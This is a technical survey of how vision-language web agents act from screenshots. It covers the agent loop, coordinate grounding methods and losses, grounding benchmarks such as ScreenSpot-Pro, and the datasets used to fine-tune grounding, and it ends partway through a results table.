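# Training Vision-Language Models to Operate Websites: Grounding Instructions on the Screen and the Role of Fine-Tuning Data

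## How an agent works a website from screenshots

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks in a browser, such as finding a flight or filling in a form. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent operates the site step by step. Web agents are a type of computer-use agent, a class that covers programs operating any graphical interface, including desktop software. Most recent web agents run on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. A small program then turns that text into clicks and keystrokes.

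A screenshot agent receives an image of the rendered web page, as a person would see it. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning an existing vision-language model on recorded web tasks, in which a short written reason precedes each action. The main question about this method is how well the agent works on websites that were not in the recordings.

### The loop of observing, thinking and acting

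The agent works in a loop. *MolmoWeb*, by Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, describes a typical one, used by the MolmoWeb agents, a pair of small open web agents from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each step the model receives the user's instruction, a screenshot of the visible part of the page, its last ten actions, and the page's address and title. It outputs a thought of a sentence or two on what to do next and why, followed by one action. The surrounding program performs the action and takes a new screenshot for the next step. The loop ends when the model outputs a closing message to the user or reaches a limit, which Gupta and colleagues set at 30 or 100 steps in their tests.

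Let *I* be the instruction, *o*ₜ the screenshot at step *t* and *h*ₜ the history up to that step. The model is a function π, which researchers call a policy, with (thoughtₜ, actionₜ) = π(*I*, *o*ₜ, *h*ₜ). A trajectory is the record of one whole attempt, starting with the instruction and followed by the screenshot, thought and action from each step.

Agents differ mostly in how much of the past they keep in the input. A long task produces many screenshots, and each one takes up many tokens, the small units of text or image used to measure a model's input. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried several settings for *Fara-1.5*, a family of web agents from Microsoft, and found the best trade-off was to keep three screenshots along with every earlier thought and action. They also include the page address, cut to one hundred characters, because two product pages at the same shop can look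 nearly identical. *HybridCUA* (2026), an agent that can use a command line as well as the screen, also keeps three screenshots but shrinks the older two, which limits the images to 3,060 tokens. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, keeps up to twenty screenshots and replaces older ones with a line of placeholder text in blocks of ten.

Once a screenshot drops out of the input, only the model's written thoughts preserve what was on it. Gupta and colleagues saw MolmoWeb, when asked to list the top news headlines, write each one into its thoughts as it scrolled and use them in its final answer, though it did not do this reliably. Fara-1.5 has a separate action for storing a fact, such as a price from an earlier page.

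### One step in numbers

Gupta and colleagues illustrate a single step with the instruction "Find the cheapest nonstop flights from Seattle to Tokyo". The history shows that the agent has opened Google's flight search, clicked on the origin field and typed "Seattle". In its thought at this step, the agent notes that the origin is in place but the destination is missing, and that it should next click on the field marked "Where to?". Its action is mouse_click(48.5, 50.2).

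Both numbers lie on a scale from 0 to 100, measured from the left edge and from the top. Suppose the browser window is 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. The program computes

- x = 48.5 / 100 × 1280 = 620.8, which rounds to 621
- y = 50.2 / 100 × 720 = 361.4, which rounds to 361

and clicks at pixel (621, 361). The next screenshot should show the destination field ready for typing. Because the scale is relative, the same output format works in a window of any size, and two decimal places are ample: one hundredth of a unit is about an eighth of a pixel across this window. The model learns to write such coordinates from a very large number of labelled screenshots.

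If the click lands in the wrong place, the model can use the next screenshot to correct it, but it doesn't always do so. Gupta and colleagues report that MolmoWeb can get stuck clicking the same spot repeatedly.

### What the agent can do

A model's action space is the set of actions it can output. MolmoWeb has thirteen actions and Fara-1.5 has seventeen, and the two sets overlap heavily.

| Purpose | MolmoWeb | Fara-1.5 |
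|---|---|---|
| Pointing | click, drag, hover | left, right, double and triple click, drag, move the pointer |
| Typing | type text, press a key | type text, press a key combination |
| Scrolling | scroll the page, or scroll at a chosen point | scroll vertically or horizontally |
| Browser | open an address, go back, open or switch tabs | open an address, run a web search, go back |
| Waiting | wait | wait |
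| Memory and user | send the user a message | store a fact, ask the user a question, finish with an answer |

Qwen-CUA outputs only keyboard and mouse events, without the browser shortcuts, so the same interface works unchanged for desktop programs. Such small actions make trajectories longer. For example, a search in MolmoWeb takes three steps, which are clicking on the search box, typing and pressing Enter. Gupta and colleagues suggest merging them into one.

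### Page code, numbered marks or pixels

An agent can receive a page as a screenshot, as HTML code, or as an accessibility tree. Browsers build this tree from the HTML for use by screen readers, and it is a structured list of the page's elements with their names and roles. An agent that reads the tree receives lines such as "[11] button 'Google Search'" and answers with the number 11. A program then finds that element and clicks it, so the model never has to give its position on the screen. Set-of-marks combines screenshots with this numbering. The program draws numbered labels over the elements of a screenshot, and the model answers with a number.

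The tree's main advantage is that it lets an agent refer to an element exactly. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) observes that a screenshot agent may spend much effort locating a field by coordinates when the application already exposes that field's identity and value. The agent can still give a wrong element number. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026) counts cases in which a model named an element that did not exist on the page, and reports that a weaker model did so far more often when its input was long.

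Gupta and colleagues give three reasons for having agents work from screenshots. The agent works from what people see, which makes its behaviour easier to interpret. It does not depend on page code, which varies between sites and changes with small updates. It also uses fewer tokens.

A screenshot takes far fewer tokens than raw HTML. For one page with 423 elements, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, counted 186,490 tokens for the HTML and 1,445 for the screenshot. The accessibility tree is also much smaller than the HTML. On office tasks in the ServiceNow platform, Enomoto and colleagues measured an average input of 56,653 tokens per step with HTML and 6,720 with the tree. Including a screenshot with the tree added only about 700 tokens. Gupta and colleagues report that the tree takes tens of thousands of tokens for some pages, so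 its size depends heavily on the site. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a screenshot agent that needed 1,196 tokens per step, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for text agents.

The extra text in HTML can also help. In the ServiceNow tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed 73.3% of tasks with full HTML and 55.8% with the tree, apparently because it could use the layout information in the code. The small open model gpt-oss-20b did worse with HTML, completing 27.6% of tasks compared with 46.4% with the tree. A model of a few billion parameters should therefore do better with the more compact input.

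Brittle page code is a weaker argument for screenshots than it sounds, because a redesign changes a site's look as well as its code. Ai2 (2026) promises that MolmoWeb "won't break when a website changes its HTML", which is reasonable when the look stays the same. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, styled after different eras of web design, with identical tasks and data. They ran one vision-language model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, without further training. Its success rate differed between the best and worst versions by 7.4 percentage points when it read HTML, 8.1 with the accessibility tree and 18.8 with set-of-marks. They attribute the larger gap with set-of-marks to a site's look changing more than its code. Fine-tuning also made a text model less robust. After training only on the oldest version, it scored 9.7% on the version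 that resembles today's web, down from 18.8% before training. Ishmam and Marino did not fine-tune any screenshot agent, so their experiment doesn't show how a trained one would fare.

The best reason to use screenshots is coverage, since an accessibility tree contains only what a site's developers put into it. *CogAgent* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points to canvas and iframe elements, whose function an agent cannot work out from the HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many commercial sites fall short of the accessibility guidelines because nobody did the extra work. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) finds that on app screens, about 43% of the elements that need a description have none, rising to 73% among input controls. These figures are upper bounds, and websites may differ from apps. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark spanning several operating systems,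 makes screenshots its main setting because they are available on every platform.

An agent with access to code, the accessibility tree and the screen can use all three. When Wang and colleagues gave large commercial models this access, the models tended to look at screenshots and act through the tree. With all three, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gained 3.75 points of partial credit over its official result on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, at 20% lower cost. Pixels alone are therefore probably not the best interface for a strong model on a system that exposes the other two, but they are the one interface that works nearly everywhere, and they keep the agent simple.

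### From text to pixels

Early research on web agents used simplified practice sites. Pages in one popular set, MiniWoB++, had 28 elements on average. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected over 2,000 tasks on 137 real sites, whose pages averaged 1,135 elements, and held some sites back for testing. Their agent read only text. Each action paired a target element with an operation: click, type or select. Whole pages were too long for the language models of the time, so a small model first ranked the elements and a larger one then chose among the top candidates, five at a time, as in a multiple-choice test. No version of the agent got every step right in more than 7.1% of tasks.

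In December 2023 Hong and colleagues presented CogAgent, an 18-billion-parameter model that took only screenshots as input and outperformed agents that read extracted HTML on the same Mind2Web tasks. A month later Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4V to plan actions from screenshots, though their best method still used the HTML to locate the element to act on. By 2025 several groups had single models that produced actions directly from screenshots, including UI-TARS, Holo1 and Microsoft's Fara-7B. Ai2 announced MolmoWeb on March 24, 2026 (*MolmoWeb*, 2026), and Fara-1.5 and Qwen-CUA came out later that year. Qwen-CUA, a much larger model with 397 billion parameters, scored 86.2 on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified from screenshots alone, against 83.4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

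### Why the models needed fine-tuning

General vision-language models were initially poor at operating websites from screenshots. Hong and colleagues attributed this partly to training mostly on natural images, which look quite different from interface screens. They also noted that the models commonly took in pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which small icons and text are hard to recognise. The weakness persisted in small models. In Ishmam and Marino's experiments, Qwen-3 VL 8B completed 0.6% of tasks from plain screenshots, while people completed 97%.

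The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to reproduce example outputs. Each step of a recorded trajectory supplies one example. The input is the instruction, the recent screenshots and the history up to that step, and the desired output *y*ₜ is the recorded thought and action. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded output more probable, by lowering −log π(*y*ₜ | *I*, *o*ₜ, *h*ₜ) over all the examples. HybridCUA's 5,023 trajectories yielded 52,227 such examples.

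The recordings come from people or from a stronger model, called the teacher, which the student model learns to imitate. Fara-1.5's students have 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and their teacher is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The teacher and student can receive the page in different forms. For most of MolmoWeb's synthetic recordings, the teacher was a Google Gemini model that read only the accessibility tree. The recording program saved a screenshot at each step and converted the teacher's element numbers into screen coordinates, so the student learned to do the same tasks from screenshots. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score, but *OpenWebRL* (2026) still describes open web agents as heavily dependent on supervised training.

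### Choosing the step and finding its target

At each turn of the loop, the model has to choose the next step, such as entering the destination, and find where on the screen to do it. Finding that place is called grounding.

In early 2024, GPT-4V was much better at deciding what to do on a web page than at locating the element to click. Zheng and colleagues tested the two abilities separately by having GPT-4V describe the next action from a screenshot, then trying different ways of turning the description into a click. When human annotators carried out the described actions, the system completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites, against 13.3% for the text-only GPT-4. On recorded pages, the best automatic method trailed the annotators by 20 to 30 points. Set-of-marks did worse still, because GPT-4V often described the right button and then gave the number of a different one.

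Ishmam and Marino found a similar gap. The model that completed 0.6% of tasks from screenshots completed 24.3% of the same tasks from HTML, where it could name an element instead of pointing at it. The comparison doesn't isolate pointing accuracy, because an agent working from screenshots also has to read the page's text from the image. Still, much of the untrained model's difficulty was in handling the image, and the two kinds of failure call for different training examples. Ai2 drew 80% of MolmoWeb's training mixture from trajectories, 15% from exercises in pointing at elements and 5% from questions about screenshots.

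## Turning words into a point on the screen

To click on something, a screenshot agent has to turn a phrase such as "the search button" into x and y coordinates. Most agents generate these numbers as they generate any other text, one digit after another. This works well on ordinary pages but much less well for small icons on large screens, so researchers have also tried other ways of pointing.

### From screenshot to coordinates

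A vision-language model starts with a vision encoder, a neural network that divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector, or list of numbers, describing each one. MolmoWeb uses an encoder called SigLIP2. An adapter then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which the language model can process. In *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026), each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels gives 40 columns and about 23 rows, or roughly 900 tokens.

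The instruction and the history become text tokens, which the language model processes in a single sequence with the image. A mechanism called attention lets each position in the sequence use the vectors at earlier positions. When the model starts its answer, the vectors at the end of the sequence can therefore combine information from the instruction and the matching image patch.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model picks one and adds it to the input for the next step. Fara-1.5, by Awadallah and colleagues, writes coordinates with ordinary vocabulary tokens, just as it writes the words of its thought. For the click at (48.5, 50.2) in the flight search, a model that writes one digit per token outputs "4", "8", "." and "5" for the horizontal position. The point lies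 in the 20th column and 12th row of patches, and the model can learn only from training that a match in that patch goes with those digits.

### The loss and near misses

The loss is the quantity that fine-tuning lowers, and developers usually use the same one for coordinates as for other text. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGrounder*, use it in the first stage of training a 4-billion-parameter grounding model. For one example with instruction *I*, screenshot *o* and correct answer tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it is

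L = −Σₖ log P(*y*ₖ | *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁, *I*, *o*)

This loss depends only on the probability of each correct token, not on how far a wrong answer is from the right one. Suppose the correct horizontal position is 485 on a scale from 0 to 1000, and two models each assign a probability of 1 to two of its three digits.

- Model A gives the last digit a probability of 0.5 for "5" and 0.5 for "6". Its loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If it picks the wrong digit, it writes 486 and misses by about 1 pixel on a screen 1280 pixels wide.
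- Model B gives the first digit a probability of 0.5 for "4" and 0.5 for "9". Its loss is also 0.69. If it picks the wrong digit, it writes 985 and misses by 640 pixels.

The loss also treats only the recorded point, often the button's centre, as correct, even though any point inside the button is a good place to click.

*Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025), which describes a grounding model from Microsoft, concludes that plain text coordinates with the ordinary loss were the most straightforward method that trained well. The developers also tried making the loss grow with distance from the target, either by giving partial credit for nearby digits or by weighting the hundreds, tens and units differently. They also tried adding a special token for each position, which could make the model collapse. One likely reason the ordinary loss was enough is that a model that has found the right element will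 usually get all the digits right, which leaves little for a better loss to fix.

*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) uses a model's uncertainty about each digit of a click's coordinates to predict whether the click is wrong. Giving more weight to the leading digits improved the prediction for misses of 150 pixels or more in all three agents tested. In EvoCUA-8B, the chance that a far miss had a higher uncertainty score than a correct click rose from 86% to 92%. For misses under 50 pixels, equal weights worked better in two of the three agents. An agent could use this signal to decide when to look again before clicking.

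### How much error an icon allows

A typical small icon measures 24 pixels across. A click aimed at its centre can be off by 12 pixels in any direction. On MolmoWeb's scale from 0 to 100, this allows the following errors:

- At 1280 by 720 pixels: 12 / 1280 × 100 = 0.94 units across, and 12 / 720 × 100 = 1.67 units down.
- At 3840 by 2160 pixels: 12 / 3840 × 100 = 0.31 units across, and 12 / 2160 × 100 = 0.56 units down.

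Two decimal places are enough to write either position, but small icons are hard to locate in the image. A 24-pixel icon is already smaller than a 32-pixel patch. Shrinking the larger screenshot to a width of 1280 pixels saves tokens, but it leaves the icon 8 pixels wide, covering a sixteenth of a patch's area. At full resolution, that screenshot takes about 8,100 visual tokens.

### Three benchmarks

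Grounding benchmarks pair a screenshot and an instruction with a box around the correct element. A click counts as correct if it lands inside the box. Three of these benchmarks appear in most recent papers.

ScreenSpot-v2 covers ordinary mobile, desktop and web screens and is the only one of the three benchmarks with a web section. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 items from high-resolution professional software, where targets are small and similar controls sit close together. OSWorld-G draws on desktop applications and tests text matching, layout, fine manipulation and refusal. In 54 of its 564 items there is no valid target, so the model should decline to click.

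ScreenSpot-Pro is much harder than ScreenSpot-v2. *GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the open model Qwen3-VL-8B at 91.7% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 49.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Icons are much harder to find than text in software development tools, where the paper's own model, GroundGUI-8B, finds 84.4% of text targets and 42.1% of icons. The gap is smaller on the web pages of ScreenSpot-v2, where the model finds 96.2% of text targets and 92.6% of icons.

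Scores from different papers are not always directly comparable. Xie and colleagues report a score of 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld-G, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 63.3% in *ConClick*. Zhang and colleagues left out the refusal items, which probably explains much of the difference. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where the two groups used the same items, their scores for the model still differ by almost five points.

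### Selecting a patch

A model can also point by choosing a part of the image instead of writing coordinates. GUI-Actor, from 2025, adds a small network that scores every visual patch against the instruction. Ai2's MolmoPoint, released in 2026, also points by selecting parts of its visual input.

The calculation resembles attention. The model computes a query vector *q* from the instruction and a key vector *k*ᵢ for each visual token. The probability of patch *i* is

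*s*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the vectors. To get a position finer than a patch, a program can average the centres of the best patch and its eight neighbours, weighted by their probabilities.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, published scores are 44.6% for GUI-Actor-7B and 60.2% for MolmoPoint-8B. These models differ in their base model and training data, so the scores don't show how much the pointing method matters. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B twice on the same 100,000 examples, once to write coordinates and once to select patches. Patch selection scored 53.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 46.3% for written coordinates. The two methods scored about the same on ScreenSpot-v2 (90.4% and 90.0%) and on OSWorld-G. Selecting patches therefore seems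 to help mainly on large, crowded screens.

Wu and colleagues then let the model search in four steps within a single answer. At each step, the model spreads probability over the patches and takes a weighted average of them as its next input. They trained the early steps to cover whole groups of elements and the last step to pick the target. This raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy to 56.3% with 3.5% more computation. Without the training on groups, the four steps reached only 54.0%, so most of the gain came from learning to narrow the search.

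PixelOne chooses a patch of the screenshot and then a pixel within it, all in one pass. Tian and colleagues first trained a slow teacher model that places a grid over the screenshot, scores the rows and columns, enlarges the two best cells and repeats the process twice. The student starts with the teacher's parameters and learns to match its probabilities. It scores all the patches at once, then scores the 1,024 pixels inside the best patch and clicks the one with the highest score.

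The pixel scores need their own training loss. Suppose ten pixels inside the button have a probability of 0.09 each and one pixel outside has 0.10. The button has 90% of the probability, but the highest-scoring pixel is outside it, so the click misses. Tian and colleagues therefore train the model to score the best pixels inside the target's box above every pixel outside it. On their larger model, this raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy by 4.1 points over a loss that only increased the total probability inside the box.

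*Seg2Click* (2026) also treats the whole box as correct. Its model predicts whether a click would be valid in each small cell of the screen, which removes the arbitrary choice of one recorded point. But the 9-billion-parameter version reached only 55.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro when Tian and colleagues tested it.

### Zooming in

A model can also locate a small target in two steps. In the method of Awadallah and colleagues, Fara-1.5 first predicts a rough region. A program crops the screenshot around that region and gives the crop back to the model, which predicts the final point. If the crop covers a third of the width and height of a 3840 by 2160 screen, the tolerance for a 24-pixel icon returns to 0.94 units across and 1.67 down.

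On ScreenSpot-Pro, zooming in for a second look at the image raised the 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5's score from 58.0% to 66.2%. The 27-billion-parameter model gained about as much, from 58.6% to 66.8%, and the smallest model gained 4.6 points. Zooming helped the 9-billion-parameter model far more than tripling its size, which added only 0.6 points without zooming.

Zooming can also reduce accuracy. When Wu and colleagues added it to their patch-selecting model, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 62.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro but fell from 90.4% to 84.7% on ScreenSpot-v2. Cropping removes an element's surroundings, and the second step cannot recover if the first chose the wrong region. Most targets on ordinary screens are already large enough, so magnifying them helps little. A web agent working in a 1280 by 720 window is closer to the case of these ordinary screens. Awadallah and colleagues also found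 that their models generally performed well without zooming at the resolutions used in training.

### Clicking the wrong element

Zhang and colleagues studied where grounding models click when they miss, which accuracy scores don't measure. They collected 161,640 predictions from ten models on five datasets and sorted the misses using a program that detects interface elements. Depending on the dataset, about 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks landed on another element, whereas random clicks would typically have hit an element 23% to 39% of the time. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. Among items that at least two models got wrong, 55% to 79% had multiple models choosing the same wrong element.

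When an agent acts on a real website, a click on an empty part of the page usually wastes one step, but a click on the wrong button can have worse consequences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to review an invoice but presses "Pay now" instead of "Review details".

Their training method, ConClick, teaches the model to prefer the target over such distractors. They found 4,292 examples in which an existing model had clicked a particular wrong element, and added the same number of ordinary examples. During training, the model's attention to each region of the screen gives that region a score *S*. An extra loss,

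−log [ exp(*S*(target)) / Σ exp(*S*(region)) ],

sums over the target, the known distractor and up to three other high-scoring regions, so it falls as the target pulls ahead. A further term requires the target to beat the known distractor by a margin.

The method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.7% to 66.0%, but the contrastive loss terms account for only 3.6 points of that gain. Training with the ordinary loss gave 59.9% on random examples and 62.4% on an equal number of harder ones.

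The method also reduced misses less than its purpose would suggest. Clicks on wrong elements fell from 33.8% to 30.3% of all predictions. Most of the improvement came from clicks on the background, which are relatively harmless and fell from 11.5% to 3.7%. Revisiting uncertain regions afterwards reduced wrong-element clicks more. Zhang and colleagues enlarge three crops, obtain a click from each, and choose among these and the original click by how well they agree. This raised accuracy to 72.4% and cut wrong-element clicks to 25.9%, but it takes up to four passes over the image.

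### Rewarding clicks that land

Reinforcement learning can train directly on whether a click hits its target. The model writes several answers to the same instruction, and each gets a reward of 1 if the point falls inside the target's box and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike the ordinary loss, this reward treats every point in the box the same, so the model doesn't have to match particular digits. GTA1, released in 2025, is an early grounding model trained with such a reward.

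Xie and colleagues use a version that compares each answer with the others. With *G* answers, the weight of answer *i* is

*w*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (1 / (*G* − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ *R*ⱼ

where *R*ᵢ is its reward. Training makes answers with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. They use eight answers. If two of them land in the box, each of the two gets a weight of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, and each of the other six gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. If all eight miss, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. This happens most on hard items such as small icons, which are the ones with the most left to learn.

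GroundGUI deals with this by adding a stage before reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the screenshot with the target outlined, plus a text hint giving the target's name and box. The student receives only the plain screenshot and the instruction, and writes the target's coordinates. Training then moves the student's probability for each digit towards the teacher's, even when the answer is wrong. The hundreds digit counts three times as much as the units digit, so this stage does account for the size of an error.

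Reinforcement learning and the teacher stage improved GroundGUI-8B modestly. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 68.0% after supervised training, 68.9% with reinforcement learning added, 69.1% with the teacher stage added instead, and 69.9% with both. Supervised training on a new dataset of about 633,000 examples had helped much more. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it raised the model's score from 49.9% to 62.4%, and the later stages added 1.5 points.

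A finer reward makes little difference. Shi and colleagues compared three rewards on the same model, which averaged 67.6% over five benchmarks before reinforcement learning. The simple reward for landing in the box raised the average to 70.5%. A reward that fell with distance from the centre raised it to 69.6%, and one shaped like a bell curve raised it to 70.8%.

They gained more by varying the wording of the instructions. Their model generates several descriptions of a known target and then tries to find the target from each one. Training rewards a description only if it stays close in meaning to the original and leads the model back to the right element. This raised the average to 72.8% and made the model somewhat less sensitive to phrasing. Given four equivalent instructions for each element, Qwen3-VL-4B, the model they started from, found 73.4% of elements from at least one instruction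 but only 56.0% from all four. After training, the figures were 75.3% and 60.5%, so a user's wording can still determine whether the agent finds an element.

### The best scores in late 2026

Tian and colleagues ran a range of open grounding models on the same benchmarks and measured the time for each click. Their OSWorld-G scores leave out the refusal items.

| Model | How it points | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | Seconds per click |
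|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-9B | writes coordinates | 96.2% | 72.0% | 78.2% | 0.58 |
| PixelOne-Pro-35B | selects patch, then pixel | 94.5% | 72.0% | 76.9% | 0.43 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | writes coordinates | 94.0% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 1.09 |
| PixelOne-Pro-4B | selects patch, then pixel | 92.9% | 68.1% | 71.2% | 0.32 |
| Seg2Click-9B | predicts a mask | 94.4% | 55.3% | 59.8% | 0.35 |
| GUI-Swift-4B | selects from fixed position bins | 89.0% | 29.2% | 45.9% | 0.12 |

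The most accurate model in this comparison, UI-Venus-2-9B, writes its coordinates as text. The advantage of patch selection in the experiment by Wu and colleagues therefore doesn't hold for every model, and good training can make up for a less direct way of pointing. The newer methods mostly save time. The fastest model, GUI-Swift-4B, loses accuracy by shrinking large screenshots before processing them. It does reasonably well on ScreenSpot-v2 but finds fewer than a third of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro.

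Zhang and colleagues reached 72.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, slightly above the best score in the table, but their method takes several passes. These results are for open models, and closed commercial models may do better.

### From accurate clicks to finished tasks

A model can ground instructions accurately and still fail most tasks on live websites. Gupta and colleagues report that MolmoWeb-4B scores 89.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 and Fara-7B, the predecessor of Fara-1.5, scores 89.3%. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, MolmoWeb-4B completes 31.3% of tasks and Fara-7B completes 34.1%.

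Errors add up over a task, but a simple calculation of their effect probably doesn't explain the gap. If a task takes ten clicks and any miss ruins it, an agent that hits its target 89.3% of the time finishes 0.893¹⁰ = 32% of tasks. This agrees with Fara-7B's result, but probably by coincidence. The same calculation gives 54% for the 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5, which scores 94.0% on ScreenSpot-v2 and completes 63.4% of the tasks. The calculation also assumes that an agent never recovers from a miss, and agents often can.

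Whether they recover depends partly on how the program picks tokens. Gupta and colleagues saw MolmoWeb click the same spot repeatedly when the program always took the most probable token. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities avoided this and raised success on WebVoyager, another benchmark on live sites, from 61.4% to 68.5%.

The Fara-1.5 family gives better evidence that abilities other than grounding matter. Awadallah and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same data. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 rose by only 2.1 points, from 92.3% to 94.4%, while success on Online-Mind2Web rose by 15 points, from 57.3% to 72.3%. The larger models were probably better at reading pages and choosing steps, which ScreenSpot-v2 hardly measures because it tests single clicks.

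Shi and colleagues tested the link between grounding accuracy and task success more directly. They kept the planning fixed by having GPT-4o decide each step while a separate grounding model located the target. Replacing Qwen3-VL-4B with their own grounding model raised average grounding accuracy by 7.6 points, but success on the desktop benchmark OSWorld rose by only 2.6 points, from 40.2% to 42.8%. On AndroidWorld, which tests phone tasks, success rose by 3.5 points. The GPT-4V agent of Zheng and colleagues failed almost half of its live tasks even when people did the clicking, so perfect pointing would not have been enough there either.

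Poor grounding can still make an agent fail, but ScreenSpot-v2, the benchmark whose screens most resemble the websites these agents work on, is now too easy to show differences between current models.

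## Examples that teach an agent to find elements

A grounding example consists of a screenshot, a phrase such as "the search button" and the point the model should learn to click. Training sets contain hundreds of thousands or millions of these examples, so developers usually have a program or a language model write the phrases. They get the screenshots and element positions in several ways, and the choice of method affects what the model learns to find.

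### Extracting examples from web pages

Web pages are a cheap source, because the browser has already computed the position of every element. Gupta and colleagues started from MolmoWeb's synthetic recordings, in which a language model carried out web tasks by reading the accessibility tree. For each screenshot in the recordings, their program

1. lists all the clickable elements in the tree, with their names and roles;
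2. turns each name and role into a phrase, either by filling in a template or by having GPT-5 write one;
3. picks a random point inside the element's box, with points near the centre more likely.

Suppose a "Google Search" button spans 580 to 700 pixels across and 400 to 440 pixels down in a 1280 by 720 window. A template might give the phrase "Click on the Google Search button". The program draws a position from a bell curve around the button's centre, (640, 420), cut off at the button's edges. If it draws (655, 414), the model has to learn the answer (51.2, 57.5) on MolmoWeb's scale from 0 to 100.

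Picking the target point at random inside each button's box partly makes up for a weakness of the ordinary loss, which treats only the recorded point as correct. Across many buttons, the targets are spread over the whole box. Gupta and colleagues intend this to make the model's clicking more robust than if it always aimed at the exact centre.

The procedure produced more than 7 million pairs, 3.4 million with template phrases and 3.8 million with phrases from GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues added 1.1 million examples from PixmoPoints, an older set of pointing questions, which they reformatted as clicks.

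The procedure can't produce examples for elements missing from the accessibility tree, or for icons that have no name in it, because the template needs a name. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) argues that automatic extraction probably favours elements with text and neglects small controls that have only an icon. Grounding models have the most trouble locating these controls.

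### Hand labels, generated interfaces and composed desktops

Feizi and colleagues avoided this problem by having people label the screens. For their dataset, GroundCUA, trained annotators thought up everyday tasks in 87 open-source desktop applications and recorded themselves doing more than 10,000 of them. The team took a screenshot from just before each action, and the annotators drew a box around every visible element and labelled it. This gave 3.56 million elements on about 56,000 screenshots, or 64 per screenshot. The average box covers 0.13% of the image, the area of a square about 51 pixels wide on a screenshot of average size. A language model then wrote instructions from the labels, and 700,000 of these became training examples.

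Developers can also generate the interfaces. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) built Jedi, a dataset of 4 million synthesised examples, in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*. They collected icons from code repositories, websites and installed software. For components such as sliders, they had a language model adapt sample code from standard interface libraries, for example to make an air conditioner slider, and then rendered the code. For whole layouts, they exported templates from the design tool Figma, which stores each element's position. Positions taken from code or design files are exact. However, Feizi and colleagues object that the generated screens are simpler than real desktops, and they count seven labelled elements per screenshot in Jedi.

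*DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) runs real applications but arranges the screen automatically. The program opens several of 19 Linux applications in overlapping windows and varies their content, visual style and resolution. It combines the accessibility tree with the window positions to work out which parts of each element are visible. Then it clicks on elements and saves a screenshot before and after each click. A language model looks at both screenshots and writes an instruction that the click would fulfil. Of the two screenshots, the model in training receives only the first. The collection has 1.2 million screens with an average of 132 labelled elements each, and 200,000 examples from it were used for fine-tuning.

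Click100k is a smaller open set of about 100,000 examples. In *Gelato*, Awadalla, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained a grounding model on it. The model scores 63.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark of crowded professional software, compared with 60.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a general model of the same size.

### Which examples help most

The number of examples is a poor guide to their value. Feizi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GroundCUA, their set of 700,000 examples, and it averaged 71.8% on four benchmarks. Jedi-7B, which started from the same base model and trained on about 9 million examples, averaged 63.9%. Feizi and colleagues also trained the same small model separately on 100,000 examples from each of five datasets, with identical settings, and GroundCUA gave the highest average.

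GroundCUA has no web pages, however, and its advantage mostly disappears on ordinary screens. The clearest evidence comes from GroundGUI, for which Xie, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on three open datasets in turn: GroundCUA; ScaleCUA, which covers several platforms; and ScreenRef, a set of desktop, web and mobile screens they built for GroundGUI.

| Training data | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
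|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 91.7% | 49.9% | 54.8% |
| ScaleCUA | 93.6% | 52.8% | 61.7% |
| GroundCUA | 91.9% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
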